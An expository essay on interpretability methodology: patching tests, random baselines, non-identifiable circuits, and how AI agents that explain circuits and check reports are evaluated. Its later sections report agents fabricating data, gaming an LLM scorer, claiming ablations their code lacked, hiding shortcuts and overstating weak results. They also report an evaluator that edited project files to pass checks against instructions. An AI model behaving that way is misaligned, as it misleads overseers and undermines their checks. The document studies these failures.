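Restoring a component's clean output in a corrupted run tests whether that output is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Putting a corrupted output into a clean run tests whether the clean output is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a component can pass either test and fail the other.

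They illustrate this with three components, A, B and C, where only C affects the model's output directly. Suppose C works only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, so a sufficiency test doesn't detect A. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so a necessity test does. If C needs only one of the two, the sufficiency test detects A but the necessity test doesn't, because B still works when A is corrupted.

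The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a real case of this redundancy. In another study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups made up for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution, so disabling it revealed only about 30% of its importance.

A late component can appear to produce a model's answer by itself even when it depends on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and outputs "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's saved output brings back the answer, because that output already reflects the head's work. A report that the neuron is sufficient would be correct, but it would leave out the head's part in the mechanism.

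To test whether a whole circuit is sufficient, researchers disable everything outside it, as Wang and colleagues did with their 26 heads. But a circuit that included every component would pass this test perfectly and explain nothing. A claim therefore also needs minimality, meaning that the circuit contains no passengers. Lan and colleagues express this as a condition on every component k in a circuit C:

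F(C without k) > F(C)

In this inequality, F must measure how far the circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's, so lower is better and removing a needed part raises F. The inequality is reversed for metrics where higher is better, such as the logit difference. A report must state which convention it uses. Otherwise, "removing the head raised the metric from 0.2 to 0.9" could mean either that the head was essential or that it interfered with the behaviour.

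Removing one component at a time can mislead when two attention heads can each do the other's job. Each head looks unnecessary on its own, though removing both would break the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically claim only that a set of components is sufficient, not that it is the smallest such set. They suggest judging size and performance together, and consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

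An impressive percentage also needs something to compare it with. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher could draw 100 random sets of 26 and measure how much performance each one keeps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, gives a formula for such comparisons that works here as well:

p = (1 + number of random cases that do at least as well) ÷ (number of random cases + 1)

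If none of the 100 random sets matches the proposed circuit, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random sets would be enough to bring p below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Claims about single heads need a similar comparison, because if the effects of all 144 heads were normally distributed noise, six or seven would still lie more than two standard deviations from the average.

Finally, the researcher must test the claim on held-out inputs, meaning prompts not used to find the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow variations for the search and a wide range of prompts for confirmation, and they warn that a patching result does not extend beyond the kind of prompt used. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components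 that seemed to carry out a particular task. Those components performed worse when the researchers changed the task's format slightly, so other parts of the model were probably involved too.

### Why a plausible account can still be wrong

An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks valid but does not reflect what the model computes. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe one from a 2021 paper on BERT, an early language model. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron and saw a clear pattern. When they used a different set of sentences, the neuron responded most to something else. Patching can produce illusions too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching a selected part of a layer's activity changed the output by activating a pathway the model does not normally use for the task.

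A simple safeguard is to run the same method on a network that has learned nothing. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues did this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. The maps could still look convincing after the researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random ones. Later researchers obtained similar results with newer methods. For example, Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into simpler parts, and found apparently meaningful features in randomly initialised language models.

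*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that predicted the emotions in the pictures.

The paper's experiments use probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Probes on BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer. The researchers repeated the test on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the copies.

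In a second test, on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the baseline of random layers. The other layers may still contain the information, but much of it is already in the words and remains after they pass through random layers. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would wrongly attribute that information to the network's own processing.

Some findings partly survive this treatment. The researchers also tested an earlier study's finding that language models represent where places are in the world. They took Pythia-160m, a small model, kept its learned word representations and randomised everything after them. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore do add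 spatial structure, but much of the apparent map was already in the word representations.

Beating a random network is weak evidence for an explanation, because several incompatible explanations may all do so. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when the available observations cannot single out one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. In every case, they found more than one explanation that met the field's criteria. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation.

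Suppose a network has two components, A and B, that each copy the input, and its output is on if either of them is on. A researcher who keeps only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly and reports A as the circuit, while a colleague who keeps only B reports B. Both circuits are sufficient and neither can be any smaller. Disabling one component at a time in the full network shows that neither account is complete, because the output survives the loss of either one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a similar case and also finds that single-component interventions resolve it. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

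Some researchers make the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, and they test it using the theory of causal abstraction. They match each step of the algorithm to a pattern of activity in the network, using a rule called an alignment map. They then transplant that activity from one run to another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for the field and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

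A successful match between a network and an algorithm is not evidence about the network if the alignment map is unrestricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, such a map can match any neural network to any algorithm, much as a codebook of unlimited length can decode any text into any message.

Hardly any researchers use unrestricted maps. Most allow only linear ones, which amount to weighted sums, because they assume that models encode information in that form. This restriction is a good defense of their studies, which Sutter and colleagues do not claim are worthless, but it makes every conclusion depend on the assumption about encoding. If a researcher tries more and more flexible maps until one fits, the final match is weak evidence.

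Other defenders hold that a network does implement one particular algorithm, even if current tests cannot identify it. They may be right, but an author who names the algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. Choosing the simplest account helps only sometimes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible circuits remained in Méloux and colleagues' experiments even after selection for both accuracy and minimality. The two papers share some authors, so they are not fully independent evidence, but Sutter and colleagues reached a related conclusion separately.

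A more practical defence is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If a circuit lets engineers predict or correct a failure, it may not matter that another circuit would have worked as well. Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can also inspect every part of a network, intervene anywhere in it and easily create random versions for comparison.

Non-identifiability limits what a report can claim about a mechanism, though narrower claims can still be useful. The evidence may support "these heads are sufficient on these prompts" without supporting "this is the circuit." Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks, and nobody can search a large model exhaustively to count the rival explanations it allows. There is little reason to expect fewer in a large model, since more components probably mean more redundancy.

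Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and doubt that short explanations of large models exist. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, and compressing its behaviour into something a person can grasp, they argue, loses the unusual cases where risks often arise. Hendrycks works on a rival approach, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons. The objection is strongest against claims to explain a whole model and weaker against a claim about one behaviour on a stated set of inputs.

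### The dispute over group operations

Even a very small network can have two credible but conflicting explanations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) explain the same kind of network, trained on the same task, but disagree about how it works. Both papers passed peer review at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

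The network receives two rearrangements of five items, such as books on a shelf, and must give the single rearrangement that has the same result as making the first and then the second. Five items can be rearranged in 120 ways, and these rearrangements form a group that mathematicians call S5. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test it on all of them.

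Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the product with each of the 120 possible answers, giving the right answer the highest score.

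The researchers had considerable evidence for the theory. Two patterns it predicted explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. When they removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the main matrix product, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. When they instead replaced the neurons' activity with the exact values the theory predicted, the loss fell by 70%. They found similar signs in networks trained on six other groups.

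Stander and colleagues instead saw neurons that sorted the rearrangements into classes called cosets, for example according to which book ends up in first place. When such a neuron fires, it rules out a possibility, such as the fifth book ending up first. Once enough possibilities are ruled out, only one answer remains. Across 228 networks trained on S5 and the larger group S6, more than 99% of neurons sorted rearrangements this way to some degree.

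They then tested predictions of the coset account on 128 networks. The account says that a neuron's inputs from the two rearrangements must cancel out in certain cases, so reversing the sign of one input should ruin the network, while reversing both should do no harm. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed one and stayed at 100% when they reversed both. They also changed the neurons so that negative inputs produced a positive output instead of zero. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the coset account could explain and, in their view, the matrix account did not predict.

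Stander and colleagues also reinterpreted the earlier evidence, showing that the output scores would match the matrix theory's predictions even if the network only counted how many cosets two rearrangements share. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number, but they did not repeat all of the earlier ablations.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons could perform the multiplication. Stander and colleagues' description fitted many possible settings of the weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

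Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors (lists of numbers) the same way a rearrangement shuffles books. A neuron's response to one of its inputs fits this new description exactly when it fits both of the old ones. The new description also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one type of four-by-four matrix far more often than another of the same size, a question they had left open. Wu and colleagues calculated that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common type and at least 100 for the rarer one.

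To test the explanations, they used each one to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. Their program builds an ideal network that works exactly as the explanation describes. It calculates how far the right answer outscores the other answers in the ideal network, then how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 10 points and the difference can't exceed 4, the real network must also answer correctly. A good explanation should give a high guaranteed accuracy in less time than trying every input.

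On 100 networks trained on S5, trying every input took an average of 2.2 seconds and confirmed an accuracy of 100%. A check based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, with results near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. A check based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. The coset explanation could still be right, because Wu and colleagues may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when turning it into a calculation. A low guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a high one is strong evidence for it.

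They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them did little to confirm it, because a network that worked differently could also pass. In an invented example where correct explanations pass a test 95% of the time and wrong ones pass it 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability that an explanation is correct from 50% to only 54%.

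Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined, even though all of them fit both of the earlier descriptions of individual neurons.

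## AI agents that explain circuits, and why agreement with published work is weak evidence

Software can already do much of the work of finding a circuit. Working out what each component does is slower, and some teams now give that job to AI agents. An obvious test is to have an agent explain a circuit that people have already explained, then compare the two accounts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues ran this test in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found several reasons to distrust the method.

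### An agent tested on six published circuits

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. It receives 20 example prompts and one component that researchers have already placed in a circuit, and it must explain what the component does. It can look up which words an attention head attends to, and it can use the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into scores for possible next words. Its instructions also require it to use activation patching.

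In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses that could explain them and designs experiments to tell them apart, often with new prompts. When it judges its explanation adequate, it submits a final description. Claude then groups components with similar functions, using only the descriptions and their attached evidence.

In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit. After seeing that the head attended to the person who was not giving anything, the agent tried other verbs, reversed the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head promotes the recipient's name and works for people but not for companies. This is close to the published account. But the agent also concluded that the head carries structural information rather than a particular name, which is hard to reconcile with its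 own finding that the head's output strongly promotes the name it attends to.

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with six published analyses:

| Model | Task | Published groups | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 6 | 18 heads |
| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 heads |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than (a war that began in 1732 must end later) | 2 | 8 heads, 4 blocks of neurons |
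| GPT-2 small | Acronyms | 3 | 8 heads |
| GPT-2 Medium | Coloured objects (what colour is the pencil?) | 3 | 27 heads |
| LLaMA-7B | Entity tracking (what is in Box F?) | 4 | 64 heads |

The first IOI entry has 18 heads instead of 26 because it leaves out the backup heads.

GPT-5 acted as the judge, matching each of the agent's explanations to the closest published description. The first accuracy measure is the share of components that the judge assigned to the right published group. The second scores each of the agent's groups in the same way and averages the scores. For example, if the judge matches a group of four heads to the Name Mover Heads and three of them are Name Movers, the group scores 75%. The third measure, which doesn't use the judge, pairs the agent's groups with the published ones to maximize overlap, then takes the share of components that fall in matching groups.

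In a one-shot system used for comparison, Claude received a fixed batch of experimental results and had to produce an explanation in a single pass. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis. Both systems came fairly close to the experts but did not consistently match them, and the agent did about as well as the one-shot system.

Some of these scores are easier to get than they look. In the greater-than task, the published grouping puts all the heads in one group and all the blocks of neurons in the other, so sorting components by type would reproduce it perfectly. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so giving every head that group's description would score 62.5% on the first measure.

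### When the published answer is doubtful

The comparison treats the experts' account as the right answer, but some published labels hold up poorly. An earlier paper had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, which attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent did not consistently find this behavior in its experiments. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label is probably incomplete rather than plainly false, since the head may behave more consistently on IOI sentences. Still, an agent that declined to use the label would have lost marks even though it had read its evidence reasonably.

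Haklay and colleagues also examined a larger case, entity tracking. The original paper described 40 heads as value fetchers, which find the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples. One attended most to the correct object in 90% of examples, another in only 2%. For 28 of the 40, the figure was below half. When they applied the logit lens to each head's output, five heads favoured a wrong object from the prompt in more than half of the examples. The heads could still retrieve the right object collectively, but the description doesn't fit many of them individually.

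Comparing final answers also ignores how a system reached them. The agent checked whether its explanations held for organisations, new verbs and ambiguous sentences, while the one-shot system could not run follow-up experiments. If both describe a head in similar words, they get the same score. Haklay and colleagues regard the extra testing as an advantage of the agent, but none of their three measures accounts for it.

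### Recall and informed guessing

Claude Opus 4.1 could describe the IOI circuit from memory. Haklay and colleagues asked it to list the circuit's heads and their roles, without web access or experiments. It correctly gave the layer and number of all three Name Mover Heads and all four S-Inhibition Heads. For the Duplicate Token Heads, it gave the three published ones and two others. GPT-5, the judge, described the circuit less accurately from memory, attributing the work to Anthropic and putting two of the Duplicate Token Heads in the wrong class.

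The agent's reports gave little sign of this. Claude did not say that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. One exception came from the one-shot system, which described a head as implementing a "name mover" pattern. The agent's scores were also imperfect, which a reader might easily take as a sign of honest work.

A model can also guess the answer without having memorised it. When Haklay and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude about the entity-tracking circuit, it replied each time that it did not know of one. Yet it often proposed an algorithm much like the published one, in which the model links each object to its box, finds the box in the question and copies its contents to the output. This algorithm is easy to guess from the task, because any system that solves it has to find the right box somehow. Researchers have also explained only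 a few circuits in detail, and the same types of head recur in many of them, so a model trained on this literature has a short list of likely answers.

Evidence from other fields suggests that recall is not always a serious problem. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, compared tasks published before and after each model's training cutoff. Among tasks of similar difficulty, it found no strong sign that agents did better on the older ones, though the samples were too small to rule out a weaker effect. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests agents on astrophysics papers, measured memorisation rates below 9%. However, when the key values were left visible in the manuscripts, some agents copied them and raised their scores by 15 to 20% or more. A model is also less likely to have memorised a number from an astrophysics paper than the IOI circuit, which interpretability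 papers and tutorials describe repeatedly.

### Mixing noise into the results

If Claude was simply reciting the IOI circuit, spoiling its experimental results should hardly matter. Haklay and colleagues tested this by mixing each result with a randomly rearranged copy of itself:

reported result = (1 − α) × original result + α × permuted result

α sets the share of scrambled results mixed into what the agent sees, from 0 (all true) to 1 (all scrambled). Suppose a head directs 80% of its attention to "Mary", and the scrambling moves that 80% to "store". At an α of 0.7, the agent sees about 24% on "Mary" and about 56% on "store". On another prompt, the false peak is on a different word, but the true peak is still on the recipient. An agent that compares several prompts can therefore still find the pattern, even when the false peak is higher.

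Both systems' scores declined little until α exceeded 0.7, then fell clearly. The fall rules out that Claude simply ignored the experiments and wrote down what it remembered, but memory may still have played a part. Claude may have used the results to choose among roles it already knew, which would also fail once the results became unreadable. The agent's instructions also told it to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so a model that knew the answer but followed this instruction would do worse with noisy data too. The stable scores at lower noise could likewise come from either memory or good pattern-finding.

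### What a match or a mismatch is worth

A hypothetical example shows why recall matters so much. Suppose 80% of published labels are right. An agent working independently finds the right label 70% of the time, and when the published label is wrong, it repeats the mistake 10% of the time. If this agent agrees with a published label, the chance that the label is right rises from 80% to about 97%. If the agent is reciting the published label from memory, its agreement leaves the chance at 80%.

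When the independent agent disagrees with the published label, the label is correct in about 57% of cases, the agent in about 33%, and neither in the rest. An evaluation that counts every disagreement as an agent error would therefore mark correct answers as wrong in about a third of these cases.

Readers of AI-authored reports usually want to know whether an agent can explain a circuit that nobody has explained before. An agent's perfect recital of the published IOI circuit is almost no evidence that it can. When a report contradicts the literature, its experiments are worth examining before anyone dismisses the report.

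### Testing whether two heads are interchangeable

To avoid relying on published answers, Haklay and colleagues devised a test based on the network itself. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes. They measured how much each swap shifted the model's next-word probabilities on 40 examples, and used the average of the two shifts as the distance between the heads.

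They then used a standard measure called the silhouette score to check whether the heads in a group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups:

score of a head = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here a is the head's average distance from the rest of its own group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A head with an a of 0.20 and a b of 0.25 scores 0.2. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. Averaged over all heads, the scores were:

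| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | One-shot, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

On the original IOI circuit, the agent's average grouping was much better than chance but well short of the experts'. Its best run beat the experts on three of the five tasks. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose among runs, which is reasonable, but the same score is then no longer a fair measure of the chosen run's quality.

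The test checks only the grouping, so an agent that correctly grouped the Name Mover Heads but called them punctuation detectors would get the same score. Two heads in different layers might also do the same job on information that the model encodes differently, so swapping them would do damage and make them look unrelated. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. Across runs, higher scores went with closer agreement with the experts on the original IOI circuit (a rank correlation of 0.74), but not on the Pythia version (0.03).

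### Circuits built with a known answer

Memorisation is less of a worry if the researchers build the circuits themselves. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small networks trained to carry out known programs, such as computing what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Because the programs are known, so is the true role of each of the 163 components. The team left out IOI because agents might remember it.

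Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role and tests it with an intervention, making up to three attempts. They ran it with newer models than Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put 79% of components in the right one of five categories, and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out what the whole circuit did in 83% of cases. The written descriptions of components were weaker, averaging 0.59 out of 1 for the best model. Sorting components into categories is a lenient test, because 72 of the 163 belong to a single category and an agent that always chose it would score 44%.

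The three strongest models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and most of their problems came in testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code runs worked, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose plans were weaker. Newer models may well make fewer coding errors.

The scores depended little on whether the agent had tested anything. When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's testing stage, GPT-5.4's accuracy in naming the circuit's task fell only from 63% to 60%, and Claude's fell from 75% to 65%. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running the same Claude model. It named the task as accurately as HyVE did, but it ran a causal intervention on only 15 of the circuits. For 12 it relied on observation alone, and for the other four it inferred the task from the examples without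 loading the network.

Success on the built circuits did not always carry over to a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The components came from a paper published after the models' reported training cutoffs. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the built circuits, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it.

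Researchers can also keep agents from recalling published answers by choosing questions whose answers are still unpublished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents handled all the engineering, but the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample.

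### What practitioners report

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (October 2025) describes several months of using agents for interpretability. In an early trial, the company gave its agent Scribe a model trained on DNA and asked it to find interesting features, meaning internal patterns that correspond to known biological concepts. Scribe found one that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Goodfire and its partners had already reported it in a preprint. As with IOI, the match alone cannot show that Scribe would have found an unpublished feature. But Scribe also charted where the feature becomes active along the genome, and others can check that evidence regardless of why the agent looked there.

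Goodfire found its agents biased towards optimism. Some made up data when they could not get the real dataset, and justified it as the trend they would expect to see. Others called a poor score "meaningful signal" or built a write-up around the one input in a hundred that worked. They also accepted 100% accuracy that came from bugs. Goodfire explains that software agents can run a test suite to see whether they have succeeded, while research has no equivalent. It gives no figures for how often these things happened.

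Goodfire uses a second model as a critic. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire also recommends running several agents on the same question and counts agreement among them as replication, but agents that share a model are not independent.

Agents also learn to produce whatever scores well. In a project for the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to describe features from a sparse autoencoder. A language model scored each description by using it to predict which text would activate the feature. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6%, the one-shot labeller Delphi averaged 83.8%, and human interpretability researchers averaged 67.6%. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The human description also covered "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%.

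Parkhamchuk and Payne believe that the scorer penalised careful qualifications, although the experts may also have written some poor descriptions. The agent's behaviour supports their view. On one feature, it reworded its explanation 45 times trying to gain 2%, without running another experiment. It also rarely used its tool for testing a feature's effect on the model's output, because the scorer gave no credit for that.

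In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the project behind MechEvalAgent, Tan argues that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Tan describes agents that reported ablations their code did not contain. On a task similar to IOI, one agent's "validation" of a circuit only checked whether a component was on the list it had been given.

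## Checking a report by running its code

MechEvalAgent is an AI evaluator that reads a report, runs the code behind it and tries to reproduce the results. Tan described an unfinished version in a 2025 talk. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), with Tan as last author, presents a complete version and describes what it found in 30 interpretability projects.

### What the evaluator receives and checks

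MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code and needs a bundle of material that reviewers rarely get: a plan (the goal, hypothesis and intended method), the final report, the code, the data, and a walkthrough of how the code works. If a research agent did the work, the bundle also includes the instructions people gave it.

The plan is useful because a finished report hides how the work developed. In *MechEvalAgent*, a blog post on an early version, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) point out that scientists usually present an idealised history of their research, while agents also record the detours. With the plan, an evaluator can notice that an agent replaced the intended method, without saying so, with one that gave a better result. Few developers publish this much. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, 83% of the systems release code but only 38% release random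 seeds and execution traces, the records of what ran.

The evaluator works through yes-or-no checklists under three headings. Coherence covers whether the conclusions match the recorded results, the code carries out every step of the plan, and the effects are large enough to matter. It also covers whether the report justifies its choices and gives measures of uncertainty such as error bars, and whether a research agent did what people asked.

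To test reproducibility, the evaluator checks whether each block of code runs and computes what it should. The same model then redoes the experiment in a fresh session, using the plan, code and walkthrough. It can't see the report, so it can't copy the conclusions or work backwards from them. A separate agent compares the new results with the old ones and fails any that differ by more than 5%. Bai and colleagues call this replication, but it is closer to reproduction because the fresh session starts from the original code.

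To check generalizability, the evaluator tests whether the finding holds in another model or on new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task. It gets up to three attempts to find a suitable case, and one success is enough.

### Thirty projects and three human judges

In ten of the projects, a research agent repeated a published study, such as the work on the IOI circuit. In ten more, it investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm or why it struggles to write a set number of words. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers, on subjects including a chess-playing network and editing facts stored in a model.

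Three of the paper's authors acted as human judges. They used the same checklists as the evaluator, reran code and tested generalizability. Only one judge assessed each project, while the evaluator assessed each project three times.

| Projects | Human time per project | Checklist items passed by the evaluator | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent repeating a published study | 1.0 hours | 75.0% | 86.4% |
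| Agent on an open question | 2.3 hours | 75.7% | 80.5% |
| Human-written repository | 3.35 hours | 78.9% | 80.5% |

The evaluator caught 67 of the 87 failures that the judges found, and raised 51 issues that they had missed. The judges needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the evaluator usually took less than 30 minutes on an agent's project and about an hour on a human-written one. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item.

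Bai and colleagues also tested an evaluator that saw only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the judges fell to about 45% on average. The drop overstates how much worse a careful reader would do, because some checklist items cover whether the code runs or the results can be reproduced, which nobody can tell from the text. The restricted evaluators also tended to mark items as failed far too often.

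### Three failures

One research agent studied how a model completes acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". It reported a logit correlation of 0.66, a measure of its circuit's quality. The fresh session got 0.72, a difference of about 9%, and the evaluator flagged the gap in all three of its runs. The agent's code had computed the metric on only the first 20 examples, and the agent did not mention this in its report. The fresh session had followed the stated instructions and used the full dataset.

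The human judge found no problem with this result. The shortcut had not inflated the agent's score, since the full dataset gave a better one, but it could have done so on another task. Rerunning the original script would probably have returned 0.66. The discrepancy appeared because the fresh session followed the instructions instead of repeating the shortcut.

In another project, a research agent looked for the IOI circuit and wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Its own code had measured how much of the model's performance the proposed circuit kept:

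performance kept = circuit's average logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference × 100

The agent's circuit recovered −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, compared with 87% for the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues published. If the full model's logit difference were 3.0, the agent's circuit would have one of about −0.13, a slight preference for the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion. The human judge also objected, but only said that the justification was insufficient. The −4.2% figure was already in the agent's notebook, so a reader could have caught this failure without running any code.

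A third agent proposed a circuit for handling unanswerable questions. In its validation test, removing the circuit had only 73% of the effect of removing random parts of the model, which contradicts the agent's claim that the circuit was important. The result doesn't prove that the circuit does nothing, because a random selection can include parts that the model needs for almost everything. The evaluator also noticed that the agent had given no reason for the circuit's size. The human judge again noted only a weak justification.

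The evaluator and the human judges each noticed details that the other missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, an agent reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron as if it applied to the whole task, but a human judge found that the number came from translation alone. In another case, a judge criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without explanation, but the evaluator found that the code switched only if the original model failed to load.

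### How much weight the counts can bear

*The Story is Not the Science* was accepted for ICML 2026. Its failure rates depend heavily on the rule that an item passed only if it passed in all three runs. Suppose the evaluator wrongly fails a sound item 10% of the time and its runs are independent. The chance of at least one wrong failure in three runs is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If an item failed only when at least two of the three runs failed it, the chance of wrongly failing a sound item would be under 3%.

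Bai and colleagues were strict because they found that Claude Code tended to avoid giving negative feedback and to read ambiguous items as passes. With a majority vote instead, more items passed and agreement with the judges rose to 89.4%. Even then, 80% of projects lacked error bars or significance tests, the most common failure.

The 90% figure for reproducibility also mixes serious problems with minor ones, so it does not mean that 90% of the results were wrong. A block of code that crashed could count as a failure even if the agent fixed the error in the next block. Repeated code could also count as a failure, and the evaluator and the judges agreed on that item only 30% to 40% of the time.

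Agreement above 80% means less when most items pass, because two judges who each passed 75% of items at random would agree 62.5% of the time. It's also unclear how often two humans would have agreed, since no project had two human judges. Of the 118 failures the evaluator reported, 51 (43%) were extra issues that no judge had found. The judges later gave its assessments average scores above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own team's tool. Per-project averages in an appendix add up to about 137 extra issues, not 51, so the two figures must come from different ways of counting.

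Human-written repositories did little better than the agents' work. One lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in its paper, and another contained a notebook that failed to open because of a missing bracket. All the generalizability failures were in human-written repositories, perhaps because their demonstration code was often tied to one type of model. The clearest difference was on the statistical item about uncertainty, which every agent project failed and 60% of the human repositories passed. Most of these types of failure therefore occur in human work too, and the study is too small to rank agents against people.

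Passing the generalizability check is weak evidence that a finding generalizes. Sometimes the evaluator checked only whether the general function of a model's early layers carried over to another model, which the judges considered insufficient. Bai, Holtzman and Tan concede that the system's generalization questions often fail to address what matters. Tan notes that human reviewers also disagree about what it means for a study to generalize.

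The most worrying behaviour came from the evaluator itself, which in early runs sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The team restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. Even so, when told to copy and rerun code exactly, the evaluator occasionally ran only some functions or altered its copy without saying so. Anyone who relies on such a check should keep the original files where the evaluator cannot write to them, and compare the code it ran with the code it received.

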